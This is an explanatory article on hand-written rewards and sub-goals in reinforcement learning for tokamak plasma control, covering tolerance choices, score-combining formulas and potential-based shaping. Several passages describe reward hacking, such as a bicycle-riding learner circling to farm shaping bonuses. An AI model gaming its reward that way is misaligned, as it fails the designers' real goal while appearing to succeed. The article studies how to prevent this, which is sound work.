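# Hand-written rewards and human-chosen sub-goals in reinforcement learning for large physical systems: where they fail and what can replace them

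## What a reward has to do in physical control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get a higher total next time. The formula that produces the reward is called the reward function. When the program controls a physical system, such as a robot arm, a fusion device or a quantum computer, experts usually write this function by hand. They often also choose sub-goals, which are intermediate conditions for the program to reach on the way to the final one. Both practices have produced working controllers, but they get harder as the physical system grows, for reasons that depend on which aspect of the system is growing.

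### Holding a plasma in place

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic coils confine a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have come loose from its atoms. Engineers often stretch the plasma vertically because a tall cross-section confines it better, but this makes it unstable. Once the plasma drifts up or down, the drift grows exponentially unless the coils push back. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 of 251 recent discharges (single runs of the machine) ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and that vertical drift caused 77% of these disruptions. The resulting forces can damage the vessel. The team trained a controller by reinforcement learning in simulation, then used it on the real machine. The plasma's average distance from its target height was typically 1 to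 5 millimetres. The controller was about as accurate as the conventional one while driving the coils less hard.

The *state* is the complete physical condition of the system at one moment. In a tokamak, it includes the plasma, the currents in the coils and the surrounding metal, and the magnetic field. The *state space* is the set of all possible states. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a tokamak in Lausanne where the observation consists of 92 sensor readings plus a description of the plasma the operators want. The *action* is what the controller does next, here sending a voltage command to each of 19 power supplies, ten thousand times a second. These voltages are the *control parameters*, the settings the controller can adjust. The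 *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An *episode* is one run, which ends after a fixed number of steps or when something goes wrong.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*, the sum of all rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward function, $T$ the last step, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of its full value. For a controller that acts ten thousand times a second, 100 steps is a hundredth of a second, so $\gamma$ strongly affects how far ahead the policy learns to plan.

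The reward is needed only during training. Once Tracey and colleagues had installed a policy on the real tokamak, its network turned sensor readings into voltages, and nothing computed a reward. A designer who trains in simulation can therefore reward quantities that are known exactly in the simulator but that no sensor on the machine can measure.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 if the plasma stays within five millimetres of its target height for the whole discharge, and 0 otherwise. This reward is *sparse*, meaning that it is zero except on success or at the end of an episode. It matches what the designer wants, but it is nearly useless at the start of training because an untrained network will lose the plasma almost every time. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains that a learner that never receives a nonzero reward has nothing to update on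 and keeps acting at random. When a reward does arrive after a long sequence of actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it.

The usual remedy is a *dense* reward, which gives a graded signal at most steps, such as a score that rises as the plasma gets closer to the right height. *Reward shaping* means adding terms like this to a reward to guide learning towards the goal. Sub-goals apply the same idea to intermediate stages. For example, a designer might reward the controller first for settling a round plasma at the right height, and only then for stretching it. In Devidze's comparison of reward types, rewarding only success preserves the task but makes learning slow. Hand-made sub-goal rewards speed up learning, but they can change which policy scores best.

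### Two jobs for one number

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) observes that, in standard practice, the designer uses one reward function both to judge the learner and to guide its learning. Sorg gives the example of a chess program meant to win as often as possible. Wins are rare and come late, so the designer might also reward the program for taking the opponent's queen, even though that is not the goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes a reward that defines the task from one that lays down "bread crumbs" towards it. For the plasma, the designer's goal is to stay within five millimetres of the target for the whole discharge. Scoring every step by how close the plasma is to the target guides a learner that has not yet found a way to do this.

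Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot even be stated with an ordinary reward, meaning one that depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. Suppose an apparatus passes through two stages and tolerates a strong pulse at either stage but not at both, and the state at the later stage carries no trace of the earlier pulse. The designer wants the three safe policies (weak pulses at both stages, or a strong pulse at only one) to tie for best. They tie only if a strong pulse earns exactly as much as a weak one at each stage, but then the forbidden policy of strong pulses at both stages earns the same as the safe ones. The designer can avoid this by letting the safe policies earn different amounts, or by adding a record of the earlier pulse to the state, which makes the state space bigger.

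Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took the two jobs apart formally and turned the choice of reward into a search problem. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for automated reward writing, the reward design problem reads:

$$R^{*}\in\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\big]$$

$R$ is one candidate reward function and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates under consideration. $M$ is the environment, real or simulated. $\mathcal{A}_M$ is the entire training procedure: a reward goes in and a trained policy comes out. $F$ is the designer's measure, the number by which the designer judges that policy, such as the fraction of discharges in which the plasma stayed within five millimetres. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, since two training runs on the same reward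 can produce different policies. $R^{*}$ is a candidate with the highest average. (Singh and colleagues originally scored the learner's whole lifetime, mistakes included, across a range of environments. The version above scores only the finished policy.)

The reward appears in this formula only inside $\mathcal{A}_M$, so changing the training algorithm can change which reward is best. The formula also implies that evaluating one candidate reward takes at least one full training run.

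The experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how different $R^{*}$ can look from $F$. A learner lives on a grid of 36 squares with food in one corner and water in another. $F$ is the learner's fitness, which goes up by one for every step on which it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but the learner cannot eat while it is thirsty. The team tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simplest choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalized thirst.

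The size of the penalty for thirst also mattered. Performance peaked when the reward was 0.04 lower for being thirsty than for not being thirsty, and it dropped quickly on either side of that value. With some rewards, the learner gained so much from not being thirsty that it did not eat often enough. Water is in effect a sub-goal here, but it is useful only within a narrow range of weights. The researchers could find that range by exhaustive search because they had four numbers to set in a world of 144 states.

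A learner with unlimited foresight would not need the hint about water. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea with a simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. They compared a reward for eating worms with a tuned reward that could also include a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. The tuned reward did not help when the bird could plan eight or more steps ahead, enough to foresee a worm from anywhere. It also did not help when the bird could not plan, because that bird moves at random whatever the reward. At planning depths in between, the tuned reward helped a lot, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

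In another version of the experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. With the worm reward alone, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than the 0.006 eaten by a bird moving at random. With the bonus, it ate 0.0745 per step, roughly two thirds of what a planner with a proper memory of where it had looked could eat. These results suggest that guidance makes up for the learner's limits, and that the right guidance depends on those limits. The experiments used toy worlds, and Sorg and colleagues offer the general claim that an unlimited learner gains nothing from guidance as a conjecture. Whether the conjecture holds hardly matters in practice, because any learner that has to control a plasma is far from unlimited.

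A reward has to match the designer's goal and also be easy to learn from, and these two jobs often conflict. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, shaping terms and other proxies for the goal can speed up learning, but they can also bias the objective or lead to *reward hacking*, where a policy scores highly on the reward while failing at what the designer wanted. Rewards that match the goal closely can be too sparse to learn from. Tracey and colleagues list the same conflict among the practical obstacles on tokamaks, where it is difficult to design a scalar reward that is learnable and also produces an accurate controller.

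### Three ways for a system to be large

People call a control problem large when it has a large state space, many control parameters, or long episodes. Each of these properties causes different difficulties.

The size of the state space depends on how many numbers it takes to describe the system at one moment. For a plasma that number has no natural limit, because the magnetic flux has a value at every point of the cross-section. Xing and colleagues start from the Grad-Shafranov equation, which determines the flux from the balance of forces, and couple it to the currents in the coils, the metal plates and the vessel wall. A change in any of these currents affects the others, so an engineer cannot treat them separately. To make the problem manageable, they approximate the plasma as a rigid body and keep only its height, radial position and total current. This is enough to hold a plasma at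 a given height, but a rigid body cannot change shape, so a designer who needs to control shape has to restore much of the discarded detail.

The number of values needed to describe a quantum processor grows exponentially with its number of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A full description of $n$ qubits takes $2^n$ complex numbers, called amplitudes. Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, and fifty have about $10^{15}$.

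Much of a large state is usually also hidden. No instrument on a tokamak measures the plasma's shape or position directly, so conventional controllers estimate both in real time from magnetic readings taken outside the plasma. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) analyses the task as a partially observable decision problem, the standard model for control with hidden state, and treats deep reinforcement learning as one way of approximating it. The bird that could not see the worm faced a small version of the same problem. When two states that call for different actions produce the same observation, a reward that works well for a learner with full information may work badly.

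Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a designer pictures particular situations and checks that the reward encourages the right behaviour in them. In a large state space, the learner will reach situations the designer never pictured, where the same reward can be counterproductive.

A system can have few control parameters even when its state space is very large. The Lausanne tokamak controls a continuous field with 19 voltages. A laser that shines equally on every qubit in a register may have two settings, strength and duration, whether the register holds five qubits or fifty. On chips with separate controls for each qubit and each neighbouring pair, the number of settings grows roughly in proportion to the number of qubits, $n$, while the state space grows as $2^n$. Having many parameters makes attribution difficult, because if fifty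 settings change at once and the overall score rises, we cannot tell from the score alone which changes were responsible.

Episode length raises a similar problem. At ten thousand decisions a second, a one-second discharge is an episode of 10,000 steps. Roy notes that the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of an episode. With only two choices at each step, 10,000 steps allow about $10^{3010}$ sequences. If the reward arrives at the end, the learner has to work out which of the 10,000 decisions contributed to it. Even a simple system can have long episodes. A pole balanced on a cart takes four numbers to describe, and the balancing can go on for hours. Conversely, a technician who calibrates a quantum chip may choose fifty settings, run the device once and read off one result, which makes an episode of a single step.

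A huge state space does not by itself make hand-written guidance necessary. Go has about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions, and programs play it far better than people do. But the rules of Go supply the reward by determining who has won, and a computer can simulate a game exactly with very little computation. Plasma control has neither advantage. No rules define a win, so somebody has to decide how to trade accuracy in the plasma's shape against accuracy in its current. Trials also take much more computation. Tracey and colleagues ran 1,000 copies of their simulator to train a policy, and they note that even low-fidelity plasma simulators need far more computation than the simulators traditionally used in reinforcement learning. Engineers use dense rewards and sub-goals because the learner gets fewer attempts and has to learn more from each one.

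As Roy puts it, reinforcement learning is appealing partly because a designer has to be able to rate solutions but doesn't have to know one, so the learner can end up better than its designer. An expert who only writes down what counts as a good plasma keeps that advantage, but one who also writes the guidance has to know something about how to reach that state. Experts know less about this as the state space grows and less of it can be observed. Which of the two jobs should a human expert do by hand?

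## How experts build a reward: the case of fusion plasma

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues tried to limit the human experts' role to judging the plasma. Their experiments were the first in which reinforcement learning controlled a tokamak's magnetic coils. A year later, Tracey and colleagues tested the effect of making the 2022 reward stricter. Both papers are now dated, but several teams still use their formulas, and the experiments on strictness explain a choice that every later designer has had to make.

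The machine is TCV, the tokamak in Lausanne described earlier. Of the policy's 92 sensor readings, 34 come from wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 come from probes that measure the local magnetic field, and 20 concern the currents in the coils.

### The case for writing a reward instead of a controller

Conventional plasma control starts with an inverse problem, in which engineers compute in advance the coil currents that should produce the plasma they want. They then design separate feedback loops for the plasma's height, radial position and current, making sure that the loops do not disturb one another. Most machines add an outer loop that corrects the plasma's shape using a real-time estimate of it. Degrave and colleagues accept that such controllers usually work, but object that each new plasma configuration takes substantial engineering effort and expertise.

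With a reward, they argue, the designer specifies what the plasma should be like, and the policy learns how to drive the coils. One neural network then replaces the loops and the shape estimator. They also advise designers to specify as little as possible, to give the learner the most freedom. One of their side results supports this. When they rewarded a policy only for holding the plasma's position and current, it produced a plasma with little vertical stretch, which eliminated the vertical instability. A designer who had added a target for the stretch out of habit could have ruled this solution out.

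The team took this approach furthest with "droplets", two separate plasmas held in the vessel at the same time. For training, they changed the simulator's starting state and wrote a reward for keeping each droplet in place while its current rose. The reward did not specify the droplets' shapes, so the policy could adjust them to keep the plasmas stable. On the real machine, the policy held both droplets for the full 200-millisecond control window. The team thinks existing methods could probably do the same, but only after a lot of work on coil programming, estimators and tuning. They did not build a conventional version, so the amount of work saved is their own estimate.

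### From a plasma to a single number

A designer first lists the targets. On TCV these can include the plasma's current, position, elongation and outline, which the policy receives as 32 points. They can also include *X-points*, where the magnetic field in the plane of the cross-section is zero and contours of magnetic flux cross. If the plasma's boundary runs through an X-point, physicists call the plasma *diverted*, because the field there leads exhaust away to a chosen part of the wall. A *limited* plasma rests against the wall instead. To change a target during the discharge, the designer gives its values at a few moments, and the program interpolates linearly between them.

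At every step, the program computes the error for each target, which is the difference between the simulated plasma's actual state and the desired one. Current is measured in kiloamperes and position in centimetres, so the program makes the errors comparable by converting each to a score from 0 to 1. For a target with many parts, such as the outline, it first merges the errors at the individual points. It then combines the scores into one number with a weighted formula. The team scaled the result so that each step of perfect control earns 0.01, which adds up to 100 over the 10,000 steps in a second.

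Some states end the simulated discharge at once and bring a large negative reward. The designers set these *termination conditions* at the machine's operating limits, such as those on coil current, and around states that the simulator models poorly, so that the policy learns to stay where the simulation is reliable. They also used the reward to work around a hardware fault. A coil's power supply could stick at zero output when the current changed direction, so they marked currents near zero as undesirable. The policy learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current, and the power supplies no longer stuck.

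In the first full test on TCV, the policy had to raise the current, stretch the plasma, move it by 10 centimetres, divert it and return it to its starting condition. The team judged success by errors reconstructed after the discharge. They considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres reasonable aims, and the typical (root-mean-square) errors were 0.62 kiloamperes and 0.75 centimetres. With minor adjustments to the reward, the same setup produced several other configurations, including very elongated plasmas. Training usually took one to three days with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel.

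### Two tolerances for every error

To convert an error into a score, the designer picks two values, called *good* and *bad*. At or below *good*, the score is 1. At *bad*, it is 0.1. For an error $x$, the formula is

$$r(x)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+\exp\left(\ln 19\cdot\frac{x-\text{good}}{\text{bad}-\text{good}}\right)}\right)$$

The constant $\ln 19$ is there only to make the score come out at 0.1 when $x$ equals *bad*, since $2/(1+19)=0.1$. (Tracey and colleagues print the scaling with its two ends swapped, although their description has them the right way round. So does the equivalent formula that Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego.)

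For the shape of the plasma, the original reward set *good* to 0.5 centimetres and *bad* to 5. Tracey and colleagues compared this with a stricter version that set them to 0 and 2.5. Putting some errors into the formula shows how differently the two behave:

| Error | Score with 0.5 / 5 cm | Score with 0 / 2.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 cm | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.0055 |
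| 10 cm | 0.0040 | 0.000015 |

Close to the target, only the strict reward distinguishes a good plasma from a very good one. If a policy cuts its error from 0.5 to 0.2 centimetres, the lenient score stays at 1, while the strict one rises from 0.71 to 0.88. Far from the target, the lenient reward gives a clearer signal. Cutting the error from 10 centimetres to 9 raises the lenient score by about 0.0037 and the strict one by about 0.00003, roughly a hundredth as much. Random noise in the policy's actions and in the simulated sensors can easily hide a gain that small during training.

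Both versions rank errors in nearly the same order, so a perfect optimiser with a single target would reach much the same result with either. Tracey and colleagues point out that real training follows local gradients rather than optimising perfectly. The tolerances therefore affect how easily the learner finds a solution as well as what the designer is asking for, so the experts shape the learning process even when they only intend to describe a good plasma.

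### Combining the scores

The designer then has to decide how much a good score on one target can make up for a bad score on another. Degrave and colleagues used either a geometric mean or a formula called SmoothMax, which Tracey and colleagues write as

$$\text{SmoothMax}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\alpha x_i}}$$

Here the $x_i$ are the scores, and the $w_i$ are weights for the importance of each target. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the worst score counts. At $\alpha=0$ the formula is an ordinary weighted average. Designers choose negative values, which pull the result towards the lowest score, so the formula's name is misleading. When $\alpha$ is below about −5, the result nearly equals the lowest score, so a policy cannot make up for neglecting a difficult target by doing well on the easy ones.

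The formula can lower the reward when the plasma improves, a side effect that neither paper analyzes. The numbers here are calculated directly from the formula and are not a published result. With two targets of equal weight, $\alpha=-5$, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined reward is 0.114. If the policy perfects the easy target, raising its score from 0.9 to 1.0 while the other stays at 0.1, the combined reward drops to 0.110. Differentiating the formula shows that raising a score lowers the combined reward whenever that score exceeds the combined reward by more than $1/|\alpha|$, which is 0.2 in this example.

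The drop is small, and progress on the difficult target raises the reward far more. Improving its score from 0.1 to 0.2 while the other stays at 0.9 raises the reward from 0.114 to 0.221. The side effect matters mainly early in training, when random exploration may hardly ever improve the difficult target. Progress on the other target then leaves the reward unchanged or slightly lowers it, even if that progress would eventually have helped with the difficult target too.

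### When a stricter reward helps

Tracey and colleagues first tested the tolerances in simulation on an easy task: holding the plasma in the shape and position it had when the policy took over. They compared the lenient shape reward, the strict one, and a schedule that started looser than both and tightened during training. The schedule kept *good* at 0 and lowered *bad* from 10 to 2.5 centimetres over six million policy updates. Each figure is an average over five training runs with a 95% confidence interval.

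| Shape reward | Current error (%) | Shape error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.353 ± 0.221 | 0.567 ± 0.221 |
| Strict | 0.238 ± 0.076 | 0.201 ± 0.057 |
| Gradually tightened | 0.450 ± 0.321 | 0.490 ± 0.196 |

The strict reward cut the shape error by about 65%. The lenient reward stops rising once the error falls to 0.5 centimetres. Policies trained on it finished at an average of 0.567 centimetres, where reducing the error further could add almost nothing to their reward. The strict reward keeps rising as the error shrinks below 0.5 centimetres. Its signal is weak at large errors, but this did no harm because the plasma started at the target.

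The gradual schedule did not clearly improve on the lenient reward. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the estimates of the *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward and guides the policy's updates, lagged behind as the tolerances tightened and the same plasma state earned less reward. The random variation in the policy's actions also tends to shrink during training, which leaves less exploration for adapting to the new reward. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them separately.

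The second task was much harder. In a *snowflake* plasma, two X-points lie close together and spread the exhaust over more places on the wall. The policy had to create the two X-points some distance apart and then bring them together. This time, the team varied the tolerances for the X-points' positions. They trained some policies with the strict reward from the start, and others with the lenient reward first and then the strict one. As a control, they also trained the lenient policies for a second phase with the same lenient reward.

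| Training | Current error (%) | Shape error (cm) | X-point error (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.848 ± 1.710 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.669 ± 0.491 |
| Strict from the start | 6.143 ± 4.602 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 1.199 ± 1.102 |
| Lenient, then strict | 0.717 ± 0.624 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.289 ± 0.027 |
| Lenient, then more lenient training | 0.502 ± 0.423 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.541 ± 0.112 |

Strictness from the start now made every average worse. With only five runs, the intervals for the lenient and strict policies overlap, so the averages alone do not establish that strictness was harmful. But the team also examined the strict policies' behavior and found that they typically failed to bring the second X-point to the right place. When the X-point was far off, the strict score was close to zero and hardly changed as the X-point moved. SmoothMax made this worse by tying the whole reward to that score,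 so a more accurate outline earned almost no reward, even though it might have helped the policy discover how to divert the plasma.

Scoring the X-points strictly in a second training phase reduced their error to 0.289 centimetres. This is clearly below the control group's 0.541, so the extra training alone does not explain the result. The first phase had already brought the X-points to within about 0.7 centimetres on average. At that distance, the strict score is about 0.6 and rises noticeably with each millimetre of improvement, while the lenient score is already about 0.94. Current and shape were slightly worse than in the control group. These differences are not statistically significant, but they could reflect a trade-off between the targets.

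The same tolerances therefore helped in one task and hurt in another, depending on how far the learner started from success. A designer cannot determine that distance from the desired plasma alone, and Tracey and colleagues conclude that "reward function design is an art".

They then tried the policies on TCV itself. On the holding task, the strict reward had halved the shape error in simulation compared with the lenient one, from 0.350 to 0.178 centimetres. On the machine, the strict policy did worse, with an error of 0.863 centimetres against 0.698. The plasma's electrical resistance that day was near the edge of the simulated range, and the team suspects that the strict policy handled this less well. On the snowflake task, the policy with the strict X-point reward had an X-point error of 1.74 centimetres, against 3.66 for the 2022 controller, but the plasma became vertically unstable and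 disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. Each result comes from a single discharge, so it is little guide to how often either outcome would happen. Together, the results do suggest that greater precision in the simulator eventually stops carrying over to the machine, whatever the tolerances.

### Later tokamak rewards

The same basic approach has been used on other machines. On DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues used the same formula to score the plasma's boundary, magnetic centre and X-point, setting *good* at 0 and *bad* at 8 centimetres. They combined the scores with $\alpha=-5$ and ended an episode when the plasma was more than 16 centimetres off. These tolerances are looser than those in the TCV experiments, but the controllers reached their targets from the first discharge without further tuning. With the better of two training methods, the average boundary error was below 1.2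 centimetres in most tests. The X-point was typically within 0.4 centimetres of its target horizontally but 4 centimetres off vertically. The team attributes the vertical error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which training did not control, so a stricter X-point score would probably not have fixed it.

A controller for many different plasma shapes needs a set of training targets as well as a reward. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026) describes a DIII-D policy that follows moving targets. Eleven numbers define each target shape, and random combinations are often physically impossible. The team therefore selected 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 plasma states that the machine produced between 2014 and 2020. During training, the target switched to another of these shapes every quarter of a second. The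 reward again used a tolerance of 8 centimetres and $\alpha=-5$. In simulation, the average shape error was 2.01 centimetres on a shape not used in training, and up to 5.21 centimetres on the most extreme shapes, where the power supplies were close to their voltage limits. The policy also carried out two shape changes on the real machine.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for the Chinese tokamak HL-3 in a simulator learned from records of past discharges. They took their targets from one successful discharge, and they note that a variety of targets makes the reward harder to design. Their reward used a smooth maximum to combine the errors in seven quantities. It also included a penalty specific to HL-3, whose power supplies allow each coil current to cross zero only once. The policy controlled the real plasma for 400 milliseconds.

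Some teams give each quantity its own formula. For the EXL-50U tokamak, *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures errors in current and radial position as fractions of the target. It uses the error itself for height, because the target height is zero. It converts the errors into scores with different curves because the quantities respond differently to the coils, and it uses the familiar $\ln 19$ curve for the current. The policy ran discharges for up to 650 milliseconds, but the network was too slow for the fast coils that suppress vertical drift, so a conventional controller handled those.

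Designers also still disagree about how to combine scores. Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, multiply them. In simulation, their policy controls the stored energy and safety factor of a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France. The safety factor measures how the magnetic field lines twist, which affects stability. The energy score falls to 0.1 at an error of 200 megajoules, and the safety factor score falls to 0.1 at an error of 2.0. A failed step gets −1. A product always rises when either score rises, so it avoids the side effect of SmoothMax. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, while scores of 1.0 and 0.1 give 0.10. But if one score is almost zero, improving the other adds almost nothing to the reward.

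The most elaborate of these rewards is for designing whole discharges in simulation. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a policy for EAST, another Chinese tokamak. It has to take a small limited plasma, raise its current and density, and turn it into a diverted plasma with two X-points. They rejected a plain weighted sum because it would let the policy trade one target against another, and used the SmoothMax formula with −5 instead. For the individual scores, they replaced the logistic curve with a *Lorentzian*:

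$$r=\frac{1}{1+(d/\gamma)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the error and $\gamma$ (not the discount factor) is the margin at which the score is one half. The Lorentzian falls much more slowly than the logistic at large errors. The strict TCV score reaches one half at about 0.93 centimetres. A Lorentzian with the same halfway point would give 0.0086 at 10 centimetres, more than 500 times the logistic score.

Even with a slow fade, the designer must choose how strict to be. For the X-points, the team set the margin to 30 centimetres, so an error of 8 centimetres still scores 0.93, whereas on DIII-D it would score 0.1. Unsurprisingly, the X-points typically ended up about 8 centimetres off. Adishchev and colleagues consider this accuracy good enough for planning a discharge but not for controlling one in real time, and they expect tighter margins and longer training to improve it.

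A policy can earn a fairly high reward by holding a stable limited plasma and never trying to divert it, so Adishchev and colleagues also had to add a bonus. Once the plasma had diverted, they added 1 to the reward at every step, as much as all the other scores combined can contribute. Tracey and colleagues had run into the same problem on another TCV task, where the reward climbed to about 80 out of 100 and stayed there until the policy learned to divert the plasma, which took several days of training. They instead shortened that time by splitting the discharge into chunks. In 1,024 simulated test scenarios, Adishchev and colleagues' policy diverted the plasma in 86% and was still holding it that way at the end in 58%. Around the transition, it stretched the plasma faster and further than the targets specified. The team thinks this may help make the transition smooth and stable, but acknowledges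 that the large bonus weakens the influence of the other targets at that point.

At the other extreme, the reward that Xing and colleagues wrote for vertical position on EXL-50U has no tolerances at all. With $Z_t$ as the plasma's height relative to its target at step $t$, the reward is

$$r_t=|Z_{t-1}|-|Z_t|$$

The reward at each step is the distance by which the plasma has moved closer to its target, and it is negative if the plasma has moved away. With a discount factor below 1, the total reward equals the starting error minus a weighted average of all later errors, so the policy must also keep the plasma close to maximise it. An episode ends if the plasma is 5 centimetres off target. Apart from the discount factor and the episode length, this threshold is the only number the designers had to choose for this reward.

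This simplicity is possible because there is only one target, so there is nothing to trade off. The EAST reward, by contrast, has ten margins, a special curve for coils near their current limit, nine numerical thresholds for ending an episode, and a bonus whose size and conditions must also be set. Experts chose all of these by hand, and the policy's behaviour depends on how they interact.

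## Why hand-tuning gets harder as the state space grows

The reward for EAST has about twenty hand-set numbers because its designers wanted to score many targets and limits. A larger state space makes tuning harder even though it does not by itself add such numbers. Designers need to know more to give good hints, and they can check a smaller share of the situations a policy may meet. Each trial of a new reward also tends to take longer. Rewarding only success would avoid most of this work, but a larger state space also makes success rarer.

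### Hints that leave the goal unchanged

A program can learn to pursue a badly chosen shaping reward instead of the goal. In a lecture on the theory of reward shaping, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

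Klassen reduces the problem to a few positions on a track. Every move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and every move toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1 point, so a program that repeats this for long enough collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that rules this out. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for more promising states. The learner then receives the ordinary reward plus

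$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Moving to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so $\Phi(s_1)$ cancels, as does every later potential except the last. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$, so the hint does not change their ranking. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some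 environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to be sure that another form is safe.

Episodes that end need an extra condition, because the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ then differs between policies, and a policy can raise its total by ending in a state with a high potential. The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes the state in which an episode runs out of time. However, if the task gives a reward only at the goal, every episode that misses the goal then receives the same total, however close it came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of episodes, giving up the guarantee to speed up learning.

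The reward that Xing and colleagues wrote for the height of the plasma on EXL-50U is closely related to this. With $\Phi=-|Z|$, where $Z$ is the distance from the target height, their formula splits into two parts:

$$|Z_{t-1}|-|Z_t|=\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_t)-\Phi(s_{t-1})\big]-(1-\gamma)\,|Z_t|$$

The bracket is potential-based shaping. The last term, a small penalty for the error at each step, defines the task. The episodes end when the plasma is 5 centimetres off target, where the potential is not zero. The leftover term is useful here because it penalises losing the plasma as if the plasma had stayed 5 centimetres off target forever. If the terminal potential were zero, a policy could avoid all further penalties by losing the plasma quickly.

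### The best hint is the solution

Ng and colleagues' result holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal choice is the *optimal value function* $V^*$, which gives the highest expected total reward obtainable from each state. By definition, the best action in a state satisfies $V^*(s)=R+\gamma V^*(s')$ on average, where $R$ is the ordinary reward. With $\Phi=V^*$, the best action earns a shaped reward of exactly zero on average, and every worse action earns less. The learner can then judge an action by the next reward instead of by a result thousands of steps later.

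But a designer who can write down the optimal value function $V^*$ has already solved the problem. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that access to $V^*$ makes the learning problem trivial, since a program could move to whichever next state has the highest value. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, note that nobody can prepare learned values before learning. In Devidze's method for designing informative rewards, the expert starts with the optimal policy and its value function.

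The size of the state space matters because $V^*$ has a value for every state. A 25-by-25 grid needs 625 values, while a system described by 50 yes-or-no variables needs about $10^{15}$. Designers of large systems instead write a formula that uses a few quantities, such as the distance to a target. This works only if those quantities determine most of a state's value. Okudo and Yamada add that good potentials are not intuitive for people. In their experiments, the natural first attempt of giving sub-goals a high potential and all other states a low one worked poorly.

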